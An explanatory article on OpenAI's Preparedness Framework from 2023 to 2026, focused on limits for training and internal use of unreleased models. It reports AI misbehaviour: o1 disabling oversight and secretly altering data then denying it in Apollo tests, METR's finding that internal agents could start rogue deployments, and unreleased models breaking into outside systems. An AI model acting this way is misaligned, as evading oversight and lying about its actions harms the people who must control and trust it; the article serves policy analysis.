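# Internal development limits in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

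## The framework, its versions and who decides

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its most advanced AI models and deciding when it may develop or deploy them. OpenAI published the first version, labelled a beta, on December 18, 2023, and replaced it with Version 2 on April 15, 2025. Much of the policy concerns the release of models, but other parts apply while OpenAI is still training a model or using it only internally, even if the model is never released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes the policy as one way of keeping the voluntary safety commitments the company made in July 2023.

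### From training to release

A model goes through up to three stages. Development is training and any other work that makes the model more capable. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company by staff or automated agents (model-based software that carries out tasks with little supervision), whether or not the company later releases it. External deployment is release to customers, partners or the public. The stages can overlap, because staff can use one saved copy of a model while training continues.

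OpenAI's own vocabulary took some time to reach this point. In a footnote to the beta, OpenAI defined deployment as ways of "releasing a technology for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology. That left no obvious place for an employee who uses an unreleased model for ordinary work. In Version 2, published as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gave no definition of deployment, but it did list significant agents "deployed only internally" among the systems the policy can cover. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had a separate heading for each stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.)

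Internal use differs from public release in more than the size of the audience. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies configure internal models differently, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) includes privilege in its definition of an internally deployed model, and its list of dangers includes models that exploit their access to weights and training pipelines. Outside scrutiny is also weaker. Customers and journalists can notice when a released product misbehaves, and companies often respond with improvements, but few outsiders can observe a model that only its developer runs. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the share of use that is internal to grow, because competition may lead companies to hold back releases for commercial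 advantage.

### Why an unreleased model can do harm

Most safety testing of consumer products, such as crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs, takes place before sale. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts this approach where the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. But it argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can put the public at risk.

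Theft is the simplest case. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. METR points out that training is harder to undo than public or internal deployment. A company can end the risks of use by withdrawing the model from its public service or telling staff to stop using it. But the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody trains or runs the model again, so halting development doesn't protect against theft unless the company also has strong security.

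Insiders can also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. Tests that a company runs just before release come too late if employees have already had the model for months.

A model may also cause harm on its own, by pursuing goals that nobody intended. METR's examples are sabotaging AI research, copying weights off company hardware and winning human supporters through persuasion or coercion, all of which it says could begin during training. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information about monitoring. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start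 small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact their own information and leave the exercise silently, and METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Any bias from these conditions probably made the published account milder.

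An actual case followed within months, in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also broken into real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The OpenAI model had no outside customers, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered it.

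Faster AI research is a less direct danger. If models do much of the work of building their successors, new capabilities may arrive faster than people can examine them. In the beta, OpenAI described the extreme form as an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which a system improves itself and so gets better at improving itself further. In Version 2, OpenAI expressed the more practical concern that its existing oversight might no longer be enough to identify and contain new risks, including risks to human control of the system. Internal use alone is enough to create this danger, even without a thief or disloyal employee, because the research happens inside the company.

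### The documents from 2023 to 2026

Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). The 27-page beta set out a scorecard on which OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several risk categories, once before safety measures and once after. The ratings would determine whether OpenAI could deploy the model or develop it further.

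By April 2025 OpenAI believed it was close to models that could do new science and act more independently. It wrote in Version 2 that the limitations of its models until then had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, but that stronger models would need reliable safeguards. Version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels, which had no operational role, and kept High and Critical as capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

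Version 2 also introduced a test for deciding which capabilities OpenAI tracks. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with its own thresholds, only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (it could not occur as described with the tools available around 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Areas that fail the test but still worry OpenAI can become Research Categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds. Version 2 treats the beta's four categories as follows.

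| Category in the beta | Place in Version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical: Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological: Research Category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: Research Categories |

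Two further Research Categories cover models that underperform on tests (sandbagging) and models that undermine the safeguards placed on them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion to other measures, including the Model Spec (the company's statement of how its models should behave) and limits on the use of its products in political campaigns.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets frontier AI law in California and the European Union. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document.

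On August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to connect safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date. The promise followed the Hugging Face breach and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Six weeks later, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices for training. As of early December 2026, Version 2 remains the latest published text of the Preparedness Framework.

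All these documents deal with very large harms, but their thresholds differ. The beta defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", including existential risk. Version 2 uses the term severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or the same hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and its definition no longer mentions existential risk. The Frontier Governance Framework has a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

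An agent that breaks into another company's servers can do real damage without causing anywhere near thousands of deaths. But the thresholds in Version 2 measure what a model can do, so a model can fall under the strictest provisions before it has harmed anyone.

### Who decides

Under both versions, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises the CEO, who decides, and the board can overrule the decision. OpenAI Leadership, which both versions define as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for a year and can serve again. The chair makes the final decision within the group.

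Under Version 2, the process starts with a Capabilities Report, in which staff compile the results of automated tests. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to particular safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The CEO or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

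The beta includes a worked example with more participants. A Preparedness team, which runs the tests and forecasts, reports that a newly trained model has reached High risk in persuasion. The SAG chair accepts the evidence. The team consults colleagues and prepares a plan to reduce the risk, the SAG agrees to it, and the chair passes it to leadership for a final decision. The board receives all the documents and lets the decision stand.

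In the beta, OpenAI promised that the Preparedness team would report monthly to the SAG, leadership and the board, that the board would receive documentation without having to ask, and that leadership would consult the board on appointments to the SAG. The Version 2 appendix on decision-making omits all three commitments and gives the Preparedness team no role. Under Version 2, however, employees can request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected violations.

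Who does the daily work has since been disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Version 2 keeps, almost word for word, a sentence from the beta that lets leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Neither version limits this to cases where there is no time to consult a committee, and both have a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies. No decision therefore requires the SAG's approval. The board is the only body in the process that can overrule the CEO, and it does so by reversing a decision that leadership has already made.

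### How OpenAI can change the rules

Amendments follow the same path as other decisions. Under the beta, any team that thought a change was necessary had to submit the proposed wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The SAG assessed the case, leadership decided, and the board could overrule them. Under Version 2, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard process. OpenAI commits to review the framework, and "potentially update" it, at least once a year. Version 2 came with a change log, but the text does not require one for future versions, and it sets no notice period.

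Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal compliance document, material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the limits on development, has no equivalent requirements.

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards without amending the framework if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

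There are good arguments for making the framework easy to change. In the beta, OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative", and a statute that froze them in 2023 would have become outdated. Flexibility also lets a company tighten its practice quickly. In August 2026, without waiting for a new version, OpenAI imposed new monitoring and security requirements on its research and said it needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework.

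The difficulty appears when a limit becomes expensive to follow. If a model reaches a level at which the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing it, leadership can stop, conclude that the safeguards are good enough, or amend the rule, all without the agreement of anyone outside the company. If the rule were external, the company could not amend it, and a regulator or court could contest the company's judgment about safeguards. Few such rules apply to unreleased models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that legal obligations attach mainly when a company releases a system, although California requires developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

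In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, when the published framework was still the April 2025 text. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, and nobody outside the company had the standing to make the update mandatory.

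## The 2023 rule: which models could be developed further

Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score, the risk rating it received with safety measures in place, was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A model's overall score was its highest score in any risk category, so a model that was Low in three categories and Critical in the fourth counted as Critical.

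| Score after safety measures | Release | Further development | Use inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Allowed | Allowed | No separate rule |
| High | Barred | Allowed | No separate rule |
| Critical | Barred | Barred, except work that makes the model safer | No separate rule |

Under this rule, OpenAI could keep training a model that still scored High after every safety measure, and could use it internally, but could not release it. The limits depended on the score after safety measures. A model that scored Critical before them could therefore stay in training if they brought its score down to High, and one that started at High could be released if they brought it down to Medium.

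### Internal use

The last column of the table follows from the beta's definition of deployment as external release. OpenAI could give a High model to its whole staff, or run it as an automated agent, without meeting any conditions specific to those uses.

The beta affected internal use indirectly, through security. OpenAI promised that if a model reached High before mitigation, or was forecast to, it would harden its defences by the time the model got there, so that nobody could evade the controls by stealing the model. It listed steps this "might require", including restricting access to a named set of people and running the model only in restricted environments with technical controls on its capabilities. Both would have changed how staff worked with a model, but they were only examples, and the Security team would decide what was needed. The steps were meant to prevent theft, and the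 beta set no limits on what an approved employee could do with the model.

Anthropic had taken a different approach three months earlier, when it counted internal use as deployment in its own scaling policy.

The gap mattered most for models rated Critical. The beta barred OpenAI from making them more capable, but did not require the company to switch them off, isolate them or delete them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what a fifth risk level would look like, one at which a developer should delete the weights as quickly as possible, and in which categories Critical was already that level. He thought it probably was for persuasion, since nobody could safely talk to a model that can convince almost anyone of anything.

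### From test to score

Scoring started with the most dangerous version of a model that OpenAI's staff could produce, which OpenAI called the "worst known case". Staff would test the base model with carefully tailored prompts, and would also test copies fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular kind of misuse, with no safety measures in place. The reasoning was that a capable attacker who got the weights would make the same kind of modifications.

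OpenAI promised to run these tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. This included testing every time effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the amount of computation behind a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz praised the schedule and noted that Anthropic had committed to testing only at every fourfold increase.

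The tests produced the pre-mitigation score, which determined how strong security had to be and guided the choice of safety measures. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting who could use it. To get the post-mitigation score, staff would then repeat the tests on the protected version, again trying to bring out the worst it could do.

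OpenAI's obligations began before a model reached the development limit. The company committed to have enough safety measures ready to keep a model's post-mitigation score at High or below by the time the model reached Critical before mitigation. This applied if the model had already reached that level or OpenAI forecast that it would. Forecasts were important because some measures, such as hardening security, take a long time to put in place. To get early warning, OpenAI planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale.

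The limit was meant to allow "safety-enhancing development". This exception is sensible because a company with a dangerous model may have to train it further to make it safer. But OpenAI gave no test for telling safety work from capability work, and the two overlap. For example, training a model to follow complicated instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Mowshowitz warned about this overlap and about how easily people fool themselves when a decision is pressing. OpenAI would continue work that was plainly about capability only if it could "reasonably assure" itself, through its usual decision process, that this was safe.

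One sentence of the development limit addressed alignment. For a model that was Critical before mitigation, OpenAI said it needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start a Critical-level task unless explicitly instructed to. This was the only condition in the limit written specifically for a model that acts on its own initiative. It did not cover a malicious employee who gives the instruction. OpenAI also did not say what evidence would be good enough or what would happen if it had none. Mowshowitz could imagine a model with Critical knowledge of biological weapons that was safe as long as nobody provoked it, but he found this much harder to imagine in the other categories.

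Tests from a year later give some idea of how difficult such evidence would have been to produce. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model trained to reason before answering, describes experiments by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. When Apollo led o1 to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down, it tried to disable the oversight in 5% of cases. In a data-processing task, it secretly altered the data to suit its own goal in 19% of cases, and when questioned it almost always denied this or made up an explanation. Without the instruction to pursue its goal at all costs, the rates were about 1% and 6%.

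Apollo had designed these situations to bring out scheming, and it thought o1's abilities as an agent were too weak for such behaviour to lead to catastrophe. The alignment sentence did not apply to o1, which was far below Critical. But a company that had to show dependable evidence about a much stronger model would have needed to address results like these. Apollo recommended monitoring models' reasoning for scheming when they do high-stakes work such as automated AI research. Much of that work would be internal use, and the beta had no rule for internal use.

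### OpenAI's own example

OpenAI illustrated the development limit with a hypothetical case in which the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique. The team redoes its estimates with this technique and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. It asks for an urgent review, and the SAG and the CEO accept the forecast.

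OpenAI then stops training the model until it has measures that will keep the post-mitigation score at High or below. It also strengthens security against everyone who would now have a reason to steal the model. The CEO approves the plan and the board does not overrule it. Monthly tests of the protected and unprotected versions show that the measures are sufficient. If OpenAI can find qualified outside auditors, they confirm this before the model reaches Critical.

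In this example, a new prompting technique triggers the rule without a change to any model. This is a strength of the beta, because a company that tied its limits to the size of a training run would have missed the danger.

The ending is less reassuring, because OpenAI resumes training and ends up with a model whose raw cyber capability is Critical, while fully complying with the rule. The pause gave the company time to prepare but did not prevent the capability. The evidence for resuming also comes from a High model, because the Critical one does not exist yet, so OpenAI would have to assume that measures that work on the High model will keep working as it becomes more capable. Nobody in the example asks for evidence of alignment, although OpenAI said it needed some at the Critical level.

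### Can safety measures protect against a model kept in-house?

Refusals are useful in a public product, where customers can reach only the version the developer releases. They do much less inside the company. In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) explains that its pre-mitigation versions lack the safety training used in its products and are trained to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe. OpenAI needs these versions for realistic tests and never releases them. But they exist on its own systems, so a thief or an employee with access could use them without having to get past any refusals.

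The protected version of a model can also fail to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan invited people to break o1's protections, 6% of the submitted attempts to obtain harmful text succeeded.

A bigger problem was how OpenAI measured the effect of safety measures. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a model that carries out long research tasks on the web. On detailed questions about creating biological threats, the version without safety measures scored above 20% at every stage of the process, even without web access. The version with safety measures refused to answer and scored 0%. Judged by that score alone, the model would have looked harmless on this test, although the information was still in its weights.

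In cybersecurity, by contrast, the model could still solve 47% of professional-level hacking exercises without web access after safety training, and its results still met OpenAI's indicator for Medium. The same kind of safety training could therefore eliminate a score in one category and leave a substantial one in another. The tests mostly measured whether the model refused the questions.

Some measures, such as an isolated network, a short access list or close monitoring, protect against a model that never leaves the company. In the beta, OpenAI separated containment measures, which address the risks of possessing a model, from measures that address the risks of using it. But putting a model on an isolated network does not make it less capable, so repeating a capability test would not reflect the protections that matter most during development.

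The beta was similarly inconsistent about release. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, but repeating a hacking exercise would not show any benefit from limiting who had access.

In the change log for Version 2, OpenAI called re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and switched to assessing how well each safeguard works. Before then, the SAG had already given o1 and o3-mini each the same rating after mitigation as before it, which OpenAI explained as erring on the side of caution.

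Mowshowitz argued that safety measures should count during a model's training only if they are in force the whole time. If a model spends any time at Critical, he argued, the danger is already there, because nobody knows that the training process itself is safe. He wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further work might take the unprotected model to Critical. If a model reached Critical by accident, he wanted the company to at least isolate it and halt training.

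The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* makes a related argument based on the beta's Model Autonomy category. A model could reach Critical in that category if it could copy itself out of the company despite the security then in place. The paper argues that such a model makes every other mitigation ineffective, so a more robust rule would forbid OpenAI to train or possess a model that even comes close.

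Better security can move a model that is able to escape back below the threshold, because whether it can escape depends on the security around it. OpenAI had promised to have its security measures ready in time, but that requires correctly forecasting when a model will become able to escape. If a model gains that ability earlier than expected, the company may find out too late. In the other categories, security doesn't change the capability. A model that can find serious flaws in any software can do so however well OpenAI guards it.

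There was also a good reason not to base the limit on raw capability alone. The skills a model needs to attack software are also useful for defending it, and OpenAI reported in the deep research card that well-engineered systems built on its current models could already help make code safer and prevent intrusions. If no safety measure could lower a score, the only way to comply at Critical would be to stop development, and the company would have less reason to develop better measures. But a rule that gives credit for safety measures needs a reliable way to judge them, and the beta did not have one.

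### How high was Critical?

The development limit applied only once a model reached a set threshold, so its effect depended largely on where OpenAI set that threshold. The definitions below cover three of the four categories. In Model Autonomy, a model reached Critical if it could survive and replicate on its own, escape from the company, or carry out AI research without people.

| Category | High | Critical |
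|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops proof-of-concept attacks on well-defended, high-value targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan by itself | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity, in all software, without human help; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training to create a known one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all to create a known one, or does the whole job when connected to laboratory equipment |
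| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest |

These are extreme abilities. Read literally, the first cybersecurity test would not cover a model that could break into most, but not all, of the world's software. Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity definitions better than most, but wanted OpenAI to replace "all software projects" with a majority or a substantial percentage of them. Version 2 partly does this by referring to many hardened critical systems.

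OpenAI also defined the High level in alarming terms. Explaining that level for weapons, it wrote that giving people with only basic training the ability to create such threats "requires drastic action". But at High it required better security and a bar on release, while allowing training and internal use to continue. By OpenAI's own account, a model could therefore be capable of contributing to a catastrophe without coming under the development limit.

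High and Critical also looked close together in places. Mowshowitz pointed out that there is little practical difference between someone who has taken an introductory biology course and "anyone", since a few billion people could probably learn the relevant material in six months with a textbook and a chatbot. If so, a model might pass through High quickly, perhaps between two rounds of tests. Anthropic had allowed for this by designing its tests to trigger slightly below the capabilities it was worried about, while OpenAI relied on forecasts.

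The Federation of American Scientists thought the thresholds' vagueness was as much of a problem as their height. Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, and a company facing an expensive halt has an incentive to choose the reading that lets it continue. The Federation wanted numerical thresholds where possible and a clear statement of how much risk the company was willing to accept. It still thought such frameworks did more good than harm, and that OpenAI's commitments were costly enough to suggest it was serious. Mowshowitz was also pleased that the framework existed and that it had a separate threshold for further training, but he insisted that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

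### The scores OpenAI published

When it announced Version 2, OpenAI listed six releases for which it had published Preparedness findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Ratings rose from December 2024 to February 2025.

| Category | o1 (December 2024) | o3-mini (January 2025) | Deep research (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | Medium | Medium |
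| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model Autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Overall | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Deep research had the highest ratings a released model could have, because a High rating in any category after mitigation would have prevented its release. For the same reason, the system cards of released products provide little evidence about the development limit, which concerned models too dangerous to release. Version 2 provides better evidence. In it, OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it did not possess any model with Critical capabilities, and that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity.

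No model reached the Critical level while the beta was in force, and there is no public sign that a forecast ever led OpenAI to pause training. This does not settle whether the thresholds were too high. A lower Critical threshold might not have stopped anything in 2024 either, because OpenAI rated no model even High that year.

Some results were close to High. In the deep research card, OpenAI wrote that several evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. In tests of o3-mini, ten experts in nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with the unprotected version. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High, but experts downgraded all eight High ratings after further reviews.

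Cybersecurity results were harder to interpret. OpenAI tested deep research on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 70% of the professional-level challenges with web access and 47% without it, but it had sometimes found hints or complete solutions online. When OpenAI removed those cases, the model's single-attempt success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. None of the figures reached the threshold for High, even with those cases included. OpenAI also cautioned that real attacks involve long chains of steps, active defences and no guarantee that a flaw exists.

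The ratings also depended on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI reported that METR ran an earlier version of o1 on a set of multi-step tasks. With METR's simplest set-up, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already available to the public. After small changes, including letting it choose among six options at each step, it did better than the best public model had with the simplest set-up, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR thought about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 had misused the tools provided.

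OpenAI described its test results as a lower bound on what the models could do. This weakens any limit that takes effect at a measured score, because a model can cross the real threshold before testing reveals it.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first published under Version 2 of the framework, which replaced the beta and has no post-mitigation score. The Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in all three Tracked Categories.

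## The 2025 rule: halting development at the Critical level

Under Version 2, a model that reaches the Critical level stays at that level regardless of its safeguards. The beta let safety measures lower a model's score to High, after which training could continue. OpenAI now assesses what a model can do first, then separately judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### Capability thresholds instead of risk scores

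To find a model's level, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. This is meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, but the result alone doesn't determine the level. The SAG also considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence, and it can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities.

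Refusals, monitoring and access limits therefore do not change a model's level. In the change log, OpenAI explained that safeguards can take many forms and that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". This fixes a problem in the beta, whose tests did not show the benefits of containment measures.

Two of OpenAI's example safeguards, unlearning and filtering training data, are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. A model without that knowledge would do worse on the tests even if it never refused a question, so OpenAI could presumably still bring a model below a threshold this way. This is plausible in biology, where much of the danger lies in particular facts and procedures, but harder to imagine for hacking, which draws on general programming skill.

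OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. In cybersecurity, the level became easier to reach because the definition no longer refers to all software. In biology and chemistry, a model that helped anyone at all to create a known threat would now count as High rather than Critical, and OpenAI could go on training it. In his review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the new biological and chemical definitions were stronger and made more sense.

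Version 2 has no thresholds for persuasion, self-replication or escape from the company, so these dangerous abilities can no longer halt development unless the model also reaches Critical in a Tracked Category.

### The halt and the safeguards requirement

In each of the three Tracked Categories, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", with slightly different wording for cybersecurity. Elsewhere, Version 2 requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whatever OpenAI's plans for release. The introduction and the passage on judging safeguards require these to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Two other passages require safeguards without stating how good they must be.

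Version 2 has a High standard, made up of required security practices and examples of other safeguards, but no Critical standard, so development of any model that reached Critical would have to stop. Once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, development can continue as long as the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The CEO or a delegate judges whether they do, with advice from the SAG.

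"Specified" is a weak condition because OpenAI can meet it by deciding which safeguards it would need, without building them or showing that they work. On the first page of Version 2, OpenAI used stronger language about deployment, promising not to deploy very capable models "until we've built safeguards" that sufficiently minimize the risk. For development, only the sufficiency requirement obliges OpenAI to put anything in place. If the company wrote a standard and then resumed training with none of the safeguards running, it would comply with the halt clause but break the sufficiency requirement.

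Version 2 is less clear about what should happen when safeguards exist but are not good enough. The options it gives the SAG in that case all concern a proposed deployment, and none involves stopping a training run. In the beta, OpenAI asked the SAG to prefer targeted, non-disruptive measures but called pausing development a "potentially necessary" last resort. Version 2 keeps the preference but drops the reference to pausing. Because OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during development, the natural inference is that development must stop if the risk is too high, but OpenAI did not state this explicitly.

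There are other gaps in the halt clause:

- **What must stop.** The beta's limit applied to "that model". Version 2 does not define development, and the clause could cover one model, its successors or all work on the capability.
- **Who sets the standard.** OpenAI did not name anyone responsible for writing the Critical standard. It also did not promise to publish it or to make it part of the framework.
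- **Whether staff can keep using the model.** OpenAI headed the relevant passage "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but the text below the heading mentions only development. A halt would stop OpenAI from improving a Critical model without necessarily taking it away from employees.

In April 2025, OpenAI probably intended to settle such matters in the update it expected to make before any model reached Critical. It had not made that update when it announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It assessed the model against the April 2025 thresholds.

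### What OpenAI requires before any release

The table shows what Version 2 requires at each level even if OpenAI never releases the model. It leaves out safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI requires at the High level in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but only for external deployment.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls meeting the High standard | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
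| Cybersecurity | Security controls meeting the High standard; misalignment safeguards meeting the High standard for large-scale internal deployment | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls meeting the High standard | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

Security is the only requirement that applies to every High model during development. The High standard includes strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication, encryption and workload isolation. More than one person has to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Staff monitor security logs around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls.

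These are sensible practices, but OpenAI did not state which attackers they should be able to stop. Measures that defeat a criminal group may fail against an intelligence agency. Mowshowitz objected that a company at the frontier should already have most of these controls, because it needs them before it has a model worth stealing.

Misalignment safeguards are protections against a model that itself acts harmfully. OpenAI said it required them in cybersecurity because a model that is skilled at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and control every other risk.

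That is a good reason to start with cybersecurity, but not to leave out the other categories. In an appendix, OpenAI acknowledged that several of its Tracked Categories pose risks from models acting on their own. Mowshowitz asked why a model rated High in biology or self-improvement should not have to meet the same requirements. The omission seems most serious for self-improvement, because a model rated High in it would do useful engineering work for OpenAI's researchers, possibly including work on the systems meant to control it. Version 2 mentions a wider requirement for reports on misalignment safeguards only as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories.

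The step from High to Critical is also very large. In self-improvement, for example, OpenAI would go from securing the model against theft to stopping work on it. A company with a model near the boundary has a strong commercial reason to rate it only High, and the SAG makes that decision partly by "holistic judgment".

### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI is training a model that in six months will be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Both versions of the framework define this ability in the same words and treat it as Critical in cybersecurity.

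The beta is stricter than Version 2 when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. The beta requires OpenAI to have enough safety measures ready by the time the model reaches Critical, and in its worked example, OpenAI stops training as soon as leadership accepts the forecast. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "start to work on safeguards" once a model seems likely to cross the threshold. It also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it requires a halt only once a model reaches the threshold. Mowshowitz repeated his earlier warning that pauses have to happen before a model reaches Critical.

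The model then crosses the Critical threshold. OpenAI has trained it to refuse harmful requests, moved it to an isolated network and set up close monitoring, but has not written a Critical standard. Under the beta, staff would test the protected version, and training could continue if it scored High. Version 2 is much stricter in this case, because the model still counts as Critical and training must stop, even if the safeguards are excellent.

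The 2025 rule also has no exception for safety work. The beta allowed OpenAI to keep training a Critical model to make it safer, but Version 2, read literally, does not. This could be counterproductive, since the company might need such training to reduce the danger. OpenAI would probably not read its own rule so literally, but it would then face the old difficulty of separating safety work from capability work, with no guidance from the text.

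If OpenAI then wrote a Critical standard and wanted to resume training, the beta would still require the protected model to score High or below. That is a definite pass mark, even if the test behind it is weak. Version 2 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, which is a better criterion but has no pass mark. Depending on how strict it is, the SAG could insist on containment and monitoring that the beta's tests would not have measured, or accept much less than the beta required, and leadership could overrule it in either case.

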